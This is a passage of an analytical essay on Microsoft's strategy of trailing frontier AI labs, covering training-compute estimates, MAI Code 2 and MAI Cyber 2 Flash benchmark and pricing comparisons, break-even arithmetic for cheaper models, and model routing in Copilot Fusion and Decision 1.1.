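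Nadella's version of the claim is therefore a little too broad. Microsoft used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, and trained three specialist models before combining their abilities in one. None of this borrows from a competitor, but it does involve learning from model-written text. The claim also doesn't cover everything Microsoft released at Ignite, since Decision 1.1 started from Google's Gemma 4 and inherited whatever Google had put into it.

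Distillation can't supply the missing factor of 2 to 8 for a model like MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft trained without distilling other labs' models. That choice makes Nadella's percentages harder to reach.

### Maia 200 and slower training

Microsoft also designs its own chip, Maia 200. In Microsoft AI's transcript of the June keynote, the speaker called designing chips and models together "a key advantage". But Maia 200 is an inference chip, meaning it runs finished models. Aleinikov puts the improvement at 1.7 times as many tokens per watt, and 许 reports that the chip already runs GPT-5.5 for Copilot in several data centres at a lower total cost.

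None of that reduces the compute needed for training. Microsoft trained the base model of MAI-Thinking-1 on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and a larger successor on about 16,000. Maia could still help a little with reinforcement learning, because a model in that stage generates huge numbers of attempted solutions, which is much the same work as answering customers. That would save Microsoft money and electricity, but it wouldn't reduce the number of operations.

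The same is true of Monitor's closing explanation, that Microsoft saves by training its models more slowly. The formula 6 × *N* × *D* has no term for time, so a slower run takes just as many operations, though spreading it over twice as many days halves the number of chips it uses at once and may let Microsoft use otherwise idle chips.

### A quarter of OpenAI's compute

The most specific evidence that Microsoft trains more efficiently than a leading lab is a claim Suleyman made to staff in October. According to 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), which relays a report by Business Insider, he compared Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which had just finished pretraining, with an OpenAI model code-named Spud, the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. He said that MAI-Base-2 had done better on a private test of how well a model predicts patterns in information, and that Microsoft had trained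 it with a quarter of the compute.

The claim was narrower than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's flagship in October was GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-Base-2 was also not yet a usable product, and Ehsan notes that Microsoft published no benchmarks for it. Outsiders can't check the one-quarter figure because OpenAI hasn't published its training compute. Suleyman may well know the true figure, since Microsoft has access to technical information about OpenAI's models.

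In November Microsoft published a score, with OpenAI's permission, according to 界面新闻's *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026). The score was a log-perplexity of 0.819, which Suleyman described as "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker claim than "better". Faisal reports that on the same test, where lower is better, GPT-4 scores about 0.91 and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. The two tests may have differed, but the published result supports rough equality with Spud and puts Microsoft behind OpenAI's newest models.

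Using a quarter of the compute would also be less remarkable than it sounds. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 in August and September, and OpenAI must have finished Spud before the preview in late June. If the runs were six months apart, algorithmic progress of sixfold a year would have cut the compute needed to 41 percent, and Microsoft's own efficiency gains would need to supply only a further factor of 1.6. If they were nine months apart, that progress would explain nearly all of the reduction.

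The claim also covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. According to Radar Digital's report of his data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Microsoft could match Spud at a quarter of the cost and still have to spend heavily to make MAI-Base-2 as useful as GPT-5.6 Sol.

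### How much compute the leaders use

A follower's percentage also depends on how much the leader spent, which outsiders mostly have to guess. In the same article, published on 4 December, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

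*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure of 10^26 includes reinforcement learning. "Most" allows for exceptions, and in a reply there Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, but McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure also helps competitors, and he supports a lower legal threshold that would bring more Claude models under regulation.

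Microsoft has published enough to estimate its own models' training compute on the same scale. MAI-Thinking-1 has 34.7 billion active parameters and trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning, so the rule of thumb gives about 7 × 10^24 operations. For MAI-Base-2, Ehsan reports 16,000 chips running for 38 days. If each chip managed 10^15 useful operations a second, a reasonable guess for this hardware, the run used about 5 × 10^25 operations. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

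| Model | Estimated training operations | Stages included |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 7 × 10^24 | all before reinforcement learning |
| MAI-Base-2 | about 5 × 10^25 | pretraining |
| Base model of GPT-5.6 Sol | about 2 × 10^26, if Suleyman's quarter is right | pretraining |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | all |

MAI-Thinking-1's training compute comes to 7 percent of 10^26 operations, but this doesn't confirm Nadella's range, because 10^26 is a ceiling. backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less". Against a Claude model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, Microsoft's share would be 23 percent, before counting the reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft's developers also compare MAI-Thinking-1 mainly with models of similar size and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model that probably took less compute than Anthropic's best.

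MAI-Base-2 is further from the range. Suleyman says it took a quarter of OpenAI's compute, but by this estimate it took about half of Anthropic's ceiling, and so at least half of what most of this year's Claude models took. How much compute Microsoft saves by following depends a great deal on which leader it is following.

Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the argument that leaders' costs are growing so fast that following is cheap by comparison. If record-setting models still take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, much of the leaders' advantage must be in their methods. A follower can't get those just by waiting, because labs keep many of them secret. McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals do. If so, some of its methods haven't spread.

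The waiting calculation assumed that a follower has the best methods of its day. If its methods are *m* months behind the leaders', the share becomes

share = 6^((*m* − lag) ÷ 12)

A follower with a six-month lag needs 41 percent of the leader's compute if its methods are as good as the leader's, 64 percent if they are three months behind, and 100 percent if they are six months behind. Microsoft would need methods nearly five months ahead of the leaders' to get even as low as 20 percent at that lag, unless it made its model narrower or had it learn from someone else's model.

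## When a cheaper model is good enough

Customers never see what Microsoft spent on training. They see a bill, and they see how often the model gets a job wrong. A cheaper model is good enough for a task when the money it saves is more than its extra failures cost:

cost of stronger model − cost of cheaper model > (success rate of stronger model − success rate of cheaper model) × cost of a failure

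The costs on the left are for one attempt at the task. The cost of a failure covers all the consequences of a bad result, including the time spent noticing and fixing it and any damage it does in the meantime. Dividing the difference in cost per attempt by the difference in success rate gives the break-even point, the cost of a failure at which the two models are equally good value.

Suppose a frontier model costs $1 per task and solves 80 percent of tasks, while a cheaper one costs $0.05 and solves 76.8 percent. These numbers are invented, but the ratios (96 percent of the performance at 5 percent of the price) are the ones Microsoft advertises for MAI Code 2 against Claude Opus 5.5. Over 1,000 tasks, the frontier model costs $1,000 and fails 200 times, while the cheaper one costs $50 and fails 232 times. The cheaper model therefore saves money overall if fixing each of the 32 extra failures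 costs less than about $30, which buys 18 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour.

A model can be good enough for a script whose author will notice at once if it breaks, but not for a change to a billing system.

This calculation leaves out the cost of checking results, which applies to every task, not just the failures. If the stronger model succeeded 99 percent of the time, a model with 96 percent of its performance would succeed about 95 percent of the time. The break-even point would fall only from $30 to $24. But the cheaper model would fail on five tasks in a hundred instead of one, and a team that had stopped reading every result might have to start doing so again.

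### Tokens, tasks and solved tasks

The cost of a task depends on the provider's price per token and on how many tokens the model uses, which varies a lot between models. Franzen reports that Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5.5 at 20 percent less per token than Opus 5, but claimed that typical work would cost about 40 percent less because the new model also needs fewer tokens.

The two measures can be far apart. Aleinikov (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5*, puts OpenAI's model at half the price of Anthropic's per token, although the difference shrinks to about 6 percent once the input passes 272,000 tokens. In Microsoft's coding tests, GPT-6.1 Sol cost 12 percent as much as Opus 5.5 per task. At half the price per token, that means Opus 5.5 used roughly four times as many tokens. (This is rough, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored.)

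The cost per solved task is the cost per task divided by the success rate. In the example above, it is $1.25 for the frontier model and 6.5 cents for the cheap one, a nineteen-fold difference. This measure counts only the cost of another attempt when a model fails. That is about right if an automatic test rejects bad results and a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, but it greatly understates the cost if a person has to find the mistake or the model fails the same task every time.

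### Microsoft's coding figures

Microsoft AI claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 98 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40 percent of the cost per task, and 96 percent of Opus 5.5's quality at 5 percent of the cost. It says that MAI Code 2 Flash matches the small models GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI, at 65 percent of the cost per task and Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic, at 20 percent.

Spcnet.it's *MAI Code 2* (2026), an Italian article, gives the scores and costs behind these percentages. Microsoft calculated its costs at half price, under a promotion that runs until 17 May 2027. The table adds the cost at the normal price and the cost per solved task.

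| Model | Average score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2, promotional price | 63.2% | $0.309 | $0.49 |
| MAI Code 2, normal price | 63.2% | $0.618 | $0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.1% | $0.761 | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | $6.306 | $9.66 |
| MAI Code 2 Flash, promotional price | 61.0% | $0.052 | $0.09 |
| MAI Code 2 Flash, normal price | 61.0% | $0.104 | $0.17 |
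| GPT-6 Luna | 55.1% | $0.080 | $0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53.9% | $0.319 | $0.59 |

The promotion affects the comparisons with OpenAI's models most. At the normal price, MAI Code 2 costs 81 percent as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, not the 40 percent Microsoft advertises, and MAI Code 2 Flash costs 30 percent more than GPT-6 Luna. The savings over Anthropic's models remain large, at 90 percent for MAI Code 2 and 67 percent for Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic may change their prices before May.

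Aleinikov gives MAI Code 2's promotional price as $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a quarter of GPT-6.1 Sol's. It costs 40 percent as much as Sol per task, so it must use around 1.6 times as many tokens. GitHub (2026), the Microsoft subsidiary that sells the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, describes the model as giving "focused responses". That may be true compared with Opus 5.5, but it seems not to be compared with Sol.

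By Microsoft's averages, MAI Code 2 saves $6.00 per task compared with Opus 5.5 but succeeds 2.1 percentage points less often, so a failure would have to cost more than about $286 for Opus to be worth its higher price. Compared with GPT-6.1 Sol, MAI Code 2 saves 45 cents and succeeds 0.9 points less often, so the break-even cost of a failure is about $50, or $16 once the promotion ends.

Most careful buyers are choosing between MAI Code 2 and GPT-6.1 Sol rather than Opus 5.5, because Sol already reaches 98 percent of Opus's average at 12 percent of the cost. A company that switches from Opus to MAI Code 2 could get over nine-tenths of the saving by switching to Sol instead.

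The 0.9-point gap is also too small to rely on. Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of the four tests in the average, has 89 tasks, so a different result on about three of them would move the average by 0.9 points. MAI Code 2 could be as good as Sol, which would make it the better buy however much a failure costs, or it could be two or three points worse.

### What Microsoft tested

Microsoft averaged MAI Code 2's results over DeepSWE 1.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-Atlas and FrontierCode 1.1. Microsoft ran the tests internally, but the benchmarks are not its own, contrary to Spcnet.it's description. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode; Scale AI built SWE-Atlas; and Stanford University and the Laude Institute built Terminal-Bench. Cognition also compares FrontierCode with DeepSWE.

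According to TrustList's software directory entry *MAI Code 2*, Microsoft ran the models in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool without subagents, which are helpers to which an agent can assign parts of a job. Aleinikov adds that Microsoft set the models to their maximum reasoning effort. That setting raises the cost of any model that reasons at length when allowed to, and it may explain some of Opus 5.5's $6.31 per task. A team that runs Opus at a lower setting would pay less and might lose little quality, so the 95 percent saving probably doesn't apply to every current Opus user.

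Aleinikov's review breaks the averages down by test:

| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | +4.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | +5.9 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | −14.4 |

On SWE-Atlas, MAI Code 2 reaches 75 percent of Opus 5.5's performance, well below the advertised 96 percent. Aleinikov calls this a cliff and concludes that the model can't simply replace Opus on complex tasks that span a whole repository (all the files in a software project). Yet both GitHub and Microsoft AI recommend MAI Code 2 for reasoning across a repository. If a SWE-Atlas task costs about as much as the average task, the break-even point against Opus is $42, compared with $286 for the average task.

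Whether a model's average score or its sharp drop on some tasks matters more depends on the work. If a team's tasks all resembled those in DeepSWE or SWE-Atlas, MAI Code 2 would solve more of them than Opus 5.5 as long as less than about 23 percent were like those in SWE-Atlas.

The Terminal-Bench result is somewhat suspect because Opus 5.5 scored so low there in Microsoft's setup. The FrontierCode result is more reassuring because Cognition measured Opus 5.5 at 54.6 percent on version 1.1, slightly below the 56.0 percent that Microsoft reports. Microsoft's setup therefore doesn't appear to have lowered the score of Anthropic's model on that test.

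Flash's average covers only DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas, according to 吴丽 (2026) in *微软编程 AI 模型*. Its 61.0 percent is therefore not comparable with MAI Code 2's 63.2 percent, which includes FrontierCode. On the same three tests MAI Code 2 averages 67.0 percent, so Flash scores six points lower at about a sixth of the cost. TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* describes the three as tests of routine coding, which is an odd description of a set that includes SWE-Atlas.

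Microsoft also ran a blind comparison of user interfaces. TrustList reports that the 258 participants preferred MAI Code 2's interfaces to a rival model's 64 percent of the time. This evidence is useful because pass-or-fail tests mostly ignore appearance, though it also comes from Microsoft.

### The security model

Microsoft's most dramatic claim is that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on the CyberGym-E2E benchmark at less than 2 percent of the cost per task. The benchmark, described in *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), uses real software vulnerabilities. An agent has to discover the flaw, produce an input that reliably triggers it, and write a repair that leaves the rest of the program working. Many earlier benchmarks tested only some of these steps.

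TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* reports scores of 92.3 percent for Microsoft's model and 91.5 percent for the larger rival. Microsoft left out 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with its training data. The 0.8-point lead amounts to six or seven of the remaining 813 tasks.

Microsoft also gave GPT-6 Astra half the reasoning budget. With a full budget it might well have scored higher, but it would also have cost more, so the halved budget makes Microsoft's model look better on quality and, if anything, understates the saving. Most of that saving comes from the price per token. Microsoft lists its model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, a hundred times as much.

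Customers can't get this saving directly, because the model will run only inside Microsoft's security products, starting in mid-December. TrustList notes that the published costs are for running the evaluation, not for anything a customer buys. If the figures hold up, Microsoft benefits first, because it can replace a more expensive model in its own products and decide how much of the saving to pass on.

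A tie with GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark is more certain than what it shows about the two models. When two models both score above 90 percent, their scores have little room to differ, and the test may not include the tasks on which one is better.

### Evidence from outside Microsoft

TrustList found no independent test that includes either coding model. The closest evidence comes from tests of other models and from developers' experience with MAI Code 2's predecessors.

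In September, Specific Labs tested frontier models on private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as getting bills right, calculating taxes and moving customers between systems (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). Neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet, so no model could have learned them in training. The test covered eight combinations of model and software on ten tasks, for 640 scored attempts. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's coding tool, resolved 38.8 percent.

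The test has only ten tasks and is older than MAI Code 2. But if the strongest models fail most of the time on this kind of work, a person has to check the results whichever model a company chooses, so the company already bears much of the cost of failure. A trailing model that reached 96 percent of the 38.8 percent success rate would fail only 1.6 percentage points more often. If its shortfall were closer to the one on SWE-Atlas, it would fail about ten points more often.

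The model Microsoft used for comparison was also out of date on the day of the announcement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and according to GitHub's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026), it caught nearly twice as many real problems in code review as GPT-6.1 Sol in early testing. That result covers only code review, so it doesn't show that the new model is twice as good overall. But the "98 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol" figure compares MAI Code 2 with a model that Copilot customers could already replace with a better one.

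Microsoft's decision to advertise scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 looks stranger because, on the same day, its subsidiary GitHub (2026) announced Copilot's results on the public leaderboard of the current version, Terminal-Bench 4.1.

Developers have used Microsoft's small coding models in Copilot since June. VS Code's *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), a July post, says the first model delivered strong quality with fewer tokens when Microsoft trained it for its code editor. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* says the next version, released in August, costs a quarter as much as the June model and includes some changes based on developers' feedback. Both accounts come from the seller, but a 75% drop in cost in about two months would be a real advantage for customers who use a lot of tokens.

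Some developers doubt that small models save anything. In the Hacker News discussion of EvanZhouDev's June post, *MAI-Code-1-Flash*, a user called bel8 wrote that for serious coding such models "tend to waste your expensive time". bel8 had cancelled Copilot the day before because GitHub had started charging by the token. But bel8 also admitted to having hardly ever used small cloud models, so the comment reflects prejudice more than testing.

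The arithmetic supports bel8's view, though. MAI Code 2 saves 45 cents per task compared with GPT-6.1 Sol, which pays for 16 seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour. The saving is gone if the developer has to spend that much longer on an average task, rereading an answer or rewording a request. The $6.00 saved compared with Opus 5.5 pays for three and a half minutes. Benchmarks don't measure this time, because they only record whether a task was solved.

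Reliability also matters when choosing a cheaper model. On 25 November, eight days after the launch, GitHub posted an incident notice titled *MAI Code 2 Degredation* (2026). One incident is weak evidence about a new service's reliability, and the larger providers have incidents too.

### Long tasks

An agent that works alone has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result, then

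chance of finishing *n* steps = *p*^*n*

A model that is 99 percent reliable at each step finishes a 50-step task 61 percent of the time, while one that is 98 percent reliable finishes it 36 percent of the time. The two would be almost indistinguishable on a test of single steps.

| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 98% reliable per step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 9 points |
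| 50 | 61% | 36% | 24 points |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 23 points |

At the first example's prices of $1 and $0.05 per task, the break-even cost of a failure on the 50-step task is about $4, down from $30. Failures on long tasks also tend to cost more, because nobody is watching and there is more work to redo.

Real agents do better than this formula predicts because they run tests and fix some of their mistakes. An agent that is 98 percent reliable per step but catches and repairs half of its errors does as well as one that is 99 percent reliable and catches none. Good automatic tests can therefore make a weaker model usable on longer jobs. But stronger models are probably also better at noticing when something has gone wrong, which would widen the gap between weaker and stronger models again.

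Even a lag shorter than the one Nadella accepts can determine whether a model can do a job at all. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into the hardest range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, although OpenAI released it only about ten weeks before GPT-6 Astra.

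AISI hasn't published a result for any Microsoft model on that range, and MAI Cyber 2 Flash is meant for defence. It is level with GPT-6 Astra on CyberGym-E2E, but that score isn't enough to infer that it could do what GPT-6 Astra did on the range.

TrustList reports that Microsoft describes its coding models as not yet tuned for very long agent tasks or fundamental science. In its Ignite announcement, Microsoft nevertheless promotes the low prices as a way to "run agents 24-7 doing real engineering work". Both can be true if an agent does hundreds of short jobs a day, but customers who give it a single long job are the most likely to be disappointed.

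### Ordinary work and the hardest work

The best argument for Microsoft's approach is based on the mix of work a software team does. The same reasoning underlies the bet on affordable, task-specific models that Smith describes in the DevOps.com article. Smith also sees the Ignite announcements as a shift from treating AI coding as a tool for individual developers to managing it as company infrastructure.

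That changes who the buyer is. A developer on a fixed subscription will naturally pick the strongest model, but a manager who pays for every token has to consider what the whole team's requests cost. If a team ran 5,000 tasks a month at Microsoft's average costs, Opus 5.5 would cost about $31,500, GPT-6.1 Sol $3,800 and MAI Code 2 $1,500. MAI Code 2 would fail about 105 more times than Opus, but the $30,000 saved would pay for nearly three hours of repairs on each of those extra failures.

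A specialized model may also come close on common tasks because it can use more of its capacity on what its customers ask for most. 商傳媒's *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026) reports that, according to Suleyman, Microsoft tries to fit more tokens, knowledge and expertise into the same number of parameters.

But failures aren't spread evenly over those 5,000 tasks. A model that trails slightly on average can match the leader on easy work and fall far behind on the hardest, which is often the work a company most wants done well. In Cognition's results, for example, Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0 trailed Opus 5.5 by 7 to 8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by 17 to 21 points on version 2.0. The newer test asks for larger changes, with reference solutions that modify 67 percent more files and 89 percent more lines of code.

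GPT-6 Astra fell much less, from 1.3 points behind Opus on the old version to 2.7 behind on the new one. MAI Code 2's deficit of 4 points on version 1.1 is between Astra's and those of the three models that collapsed, and SWE-2, which trailed by a similar 4.6 points, collapsed with them. The old score isn't enough to tell whether Microsoft's model would hold up like Astra or collapse like the others, but the SWE-Atlas result suggests it would collapse.

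A cheaper model can be worth using even when it performs much worse. If MAI Code 2's success rate were 20 percentage points below Opus 5.5's but it saved $6 a task, it would be the better value wherever a failure cost less than $30. Plenty of coding work falls below that threshold, such as explaining a function or drafting tests that someone will read anyway. *GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Popular AI, 2026) divides work between its two models in a similar way. It recommends GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model, for routine changes and high volumes, and Opus for ambiguous debugging, difficult changes across a repository and unattended jobs where a bad run wastes a lot of someone's time.

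A weak result on the hardest jobs doesn't rule out the cheap model for everything else, because a company can keep a stronger model for those jobs. But it has to know which jobs they are. Spcnet.it advises teams to try a new model on real tasks from their own repositories before making it the default. About 100 tasks per model would usually be enough to distinguish a difference as big as the one on SWE-Atlas from chance, but confirming a 2-point difference would take around 4,000 per model. At $6.31 a task, running Opus on that many would cost about $25,000.

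## Matching the model to the task

Microsoft offers companies both strong models for their hardest jobs and cheap ones for the rest. In early September, GitHub added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to GitHub Copilot (GitHub, 2026). It added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, the day OpenAI released them. MAI Code 2 arrived the same day.

This is the main reason Microsoft can accept a lag in its own models. What matters to a customer is the best model on offer, whoever trained it:

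customer's lag = smallest lag of any model the product offers

If Microsoft's best model is five months behind but Copilot offers a new frontier model from its first day, the customer's lag is zero. (This depends on the plan. GitHub left Fable 5.1 out of the Copilot Pro plan, which did get Gemini 3.8 Flash.)

### The Costco of AI

Routing means sending each task to one of several models according to its difficulty, price or type. According to Parekh, who draws on reporting by The Information, Microsoft built a router for Copilot in Office around its own language model. The router picks the cheapest model that can do the job without a loss of quality. Most Office users leave Copilot in "auto" mode, which lets the router choose.

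Charles Lamanna, who runs Office and Copilot, tells his staff that Microsoft should be "the Costco of AI", after the American warehouse chain known for low prices. He contrasts this with a boutique that only the best programmers and researchers can use, and promises to "drive all these prices down, so everyone can enjoy it". The comparison also fits because Costco sells its own brand next to famous ones.

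In Office, "cheapest" seems to mean cheapest for Microsoft. Its partnership with OpenAI lets it run OpenAI's models without paying a fee, though it still needs the chips and electricity. Microsoft is on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year to use Claude in Copilot, or roughly $67 for each of Copilot's 30 million or so corporate users. When OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's in recent months, Lamanna had Copilot use OpenAI's more for long tasks.

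A Microsoft model therefore saves the company a lot when it replaces Claude in Office, but only the difference in running costs when it replaces one of OpenAI's models.

### Decision engines

A router must choose quickly and cheaply, or it will cancel out the savings it produces. In his 6 December essay, Nadella recommends decision engines, small models that choose one answer from a fixed list in milliseconds. Constantin reports that Microsoft and its customers put them in front of large models to judge whether a request needs one.

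Microsoft's product of this kind, Decision 1.1, reads a request once and gives each permitted option a probability, whereas a general language model needs another pass for every token it writes. In Microsoft's (2026) example, a customer writes, "I was charged twice for my subscription," and Decision 1.1 picks one of the application's three options (billing, technical support and account management).

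Speed matters because an agent often has to settle one step before it can start the next. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026) gives the example of 20 decisions in a row, where a delay of 100 milliseconds on each adds two seconds in total. In Microsoft's own tests, the model's first version, released on 9 October, was 35 times as fast as GPT-6 Sol. Microsoft says version 1.1 is more than twice as fast as the first version.

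Microsoft charges $0.042 per million input tokens for routing and nothing for output. At 1,000 tokens a request, one dollar buys almost 24,000 routing decisions, so wrong decisions are a bigger concern than the price.

Microsoft built both versions on other companies' models. The first used Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Microsoft said it would soon try other bases, including MAI's and OpenAI's. Less than six weeks later it released version 1.1, built on Google's Gemma 4. Perhaps no small MAI model was as good a starting point, or none was ready in time.

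Microsoft also followed other companies into decision models. Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026) credits the startup TypeSafe with starting the category through its Jev models. Dozens of imitations followed, including one that an Amazon engineer built in a weekend. By October, decision models handled more than a quarter of the AI requests routed by Vercel, a web-hosting company. TypeSafe still dominates, though 商傳媒 reports that more than 4,000 business customers already use Microsoft's model.

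### Copilot Fusion

GitHub (2026) made Copilot Fusion, its routing system for programmers, generally available on 28 October. A developer chooses an effort level (Standard, High or Max), and Fusion chooses the models and how to combine them. It has three ways of working:

- Single: one model does the whole task.
- Cascade: an efficient model makes a first attempt, and a judge model either accepts the result or passes the task to a stronger model, which starts afresh.
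- Critique: one model drafts an answer, another reviews it without being able to change any files, and the first revises its draft.

GitHub's *Project HydraFusion*, which describes the research preview behind Fusion, adds that the reviewer comes from a different model family. GitHub doesn't explain the choice in detail, but two models from the same family are presumably more likely to miss the same mistakes. The drafting model revises only once, which keeps the cost down.

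The best evidence on Fusion comes from Artificial Analysis, which tested the Max level on its Coding Agent Index. *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* (Franzen, 2026) reports the results. Devin Fusion, a rival routing system, combines Claude Opus 5.5 with the small model GPT-6 Luna.

| System | Overall score | FrontierCode score | Average cost per task |
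|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Fusion Max | 60 | 51 | $5.59 |
| Devin Fusion | 62 | 54 | $8.00 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | about 62 | 56 | $11.42 |

Fusion Max came within two points of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about half the cost. It also used about half as many tokens, so the average price per token was nearly the same. Almost all of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens rather than cheaper models. On FrontierCode, Fusion trailed Claude Code by five points.

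GitHub's own figures are more favorable. On the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.1, GitHub reports that Fusion Max solved 71.2 percent of tasks, 5.4 points more than Opus 5.5, at 57 percent lower cost. Nadella has promoted savings of up to 77 percent, but Franzen traces that figure to GitHub's own tests. For the research preview, GitHub published savings of 36 to 67 percent against Opus 5 on three benchmarks. Those savings came from the best configuration GitHub found after repeatedly tuning the system on the same benchmarks, so they would probably be smaller on new work.

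None of this is evidence for Microsoft's own models, because the models that Artificial Analysis identified in Fusion's pool came from OpenAI and Anthropic. When GitHub added MAI Code 2 on 17 November, it put the model in Standard, the level for everyday coding, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra went into High and Claude Sonnet 5.5 into Max. The results for Max show that routing among the leading labs' models can work, but it is still unclear how well Standard performs with a Microsoft model included.

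The case for Standard rests mostly on a testimonial from Hari Pokhrel, an engineer at AT&T. He told GitHub that developers used to pick a powerful model for a complex task and then forget to switch back, and that Fusion prevents this. He gave no figures and was speaking before MAI Code 2 was added, but the problem he describes is plausible.

GitHub bills customers for every model Fusion uses, at that model's normal rate less a temporary 30 percent discount. When a cascade escalates to a stronger model, the customer pays for both the rejected draft and the stronger model's work.

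Companies that build their own applications can use a similar router in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI developers. The router has a cost-saving mode, a quality mode meant for fields such as law and healthcare, and a balanced mode.

### What a wrong turn costs

A made-up example shows how much depends on the router's accuracy. Suppose 80 percent of a company's tasks are easy and 20 percent are hard. A cheap model costs $0.05 per task and always succeeds on the easy ones but never on the hard ones. A strong model costs $1 and succeeds on everything. (A twentyfold difference in price is realistic. In a Microsoft price list, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 25 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Luna, before a promotion narrowed the gap.)

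With perfect routing, the average cost is

0.8 × $0.05 + 0.2 × $1 = $0.24

Now suppose the router sends a tenth of the hard tasks to the cheap model by mistake. They fail, and each costs $30 to repair:

0.82 × $0.05 + 0.18 × $1 + 0.02 × $30 ≈ $0.82

Only 2 percent of all tasks went wrong, but the cost more than tripled and most of the saving disappeared.

| How the company assigns tasks | Average cost per task |
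|---|---|
| Everything to the strong model | $1.00 |
| Perfect routing | $0.24 |
| 10% of hard tasks go to the cheap model | $0.82 |
| 13% of hard tasks go to the cheap model | $1.00 |
| Everything to the cheap model | $6.05 |

If the router misjudges more than about 13 percent of the hard tasks, the company would do better to send every task to the strong model.

Sending an easy task to the strong model wastes 95 cents, while sending a hard one to the cheap model wastes about $29. A router should therefore use the cheap model only when the chance that a task is hard is below $0.95 ÷ $30, or about 3 percent. This is the break-even rule for a single model, applied to one task at a time. A calibrated confidence score is so useful here because a router can be right most of the time and still be unable to distinguish a 3 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

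The example overstates the cost of misrouting in one respect, because it assumes the strong model never fails, and real ones do. If the strong model failed on half of the hard tasks, and repairs cost the same, sending a hard task to the cheap model would waste only about $14.

### The Two Frontiers of Intelligence

In his essay, Nadella extends this practice into a general argument about how companies should buy AI. In passages quoted in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's AI question for every business* (Estrada, 2026), he compares making models more capable without considering results and cost to "building a railroad to nowhere". He says a company should start from the outcome it wants, write tests tied to business results, and "route by difficulty". It should then keep checking whether the next run gets a better outcome, or the same one for less money.

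The advice depends on four premises:

- Extra intelligence brings falling returns on a given task.
- Current models can already do much office work.
- A company can judge a task's difficulty beforehand.
- It can swap one model for another.

#### Falling returns

George Stigler's paper of 1961 was about shoppers looking for the lowest price. Suppose sellers' prices are spread evenly between $100 and $200. A shopper who asks *n* sellers can expect a lowest price of

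$100 + $100 ÷ (*n* + 1)

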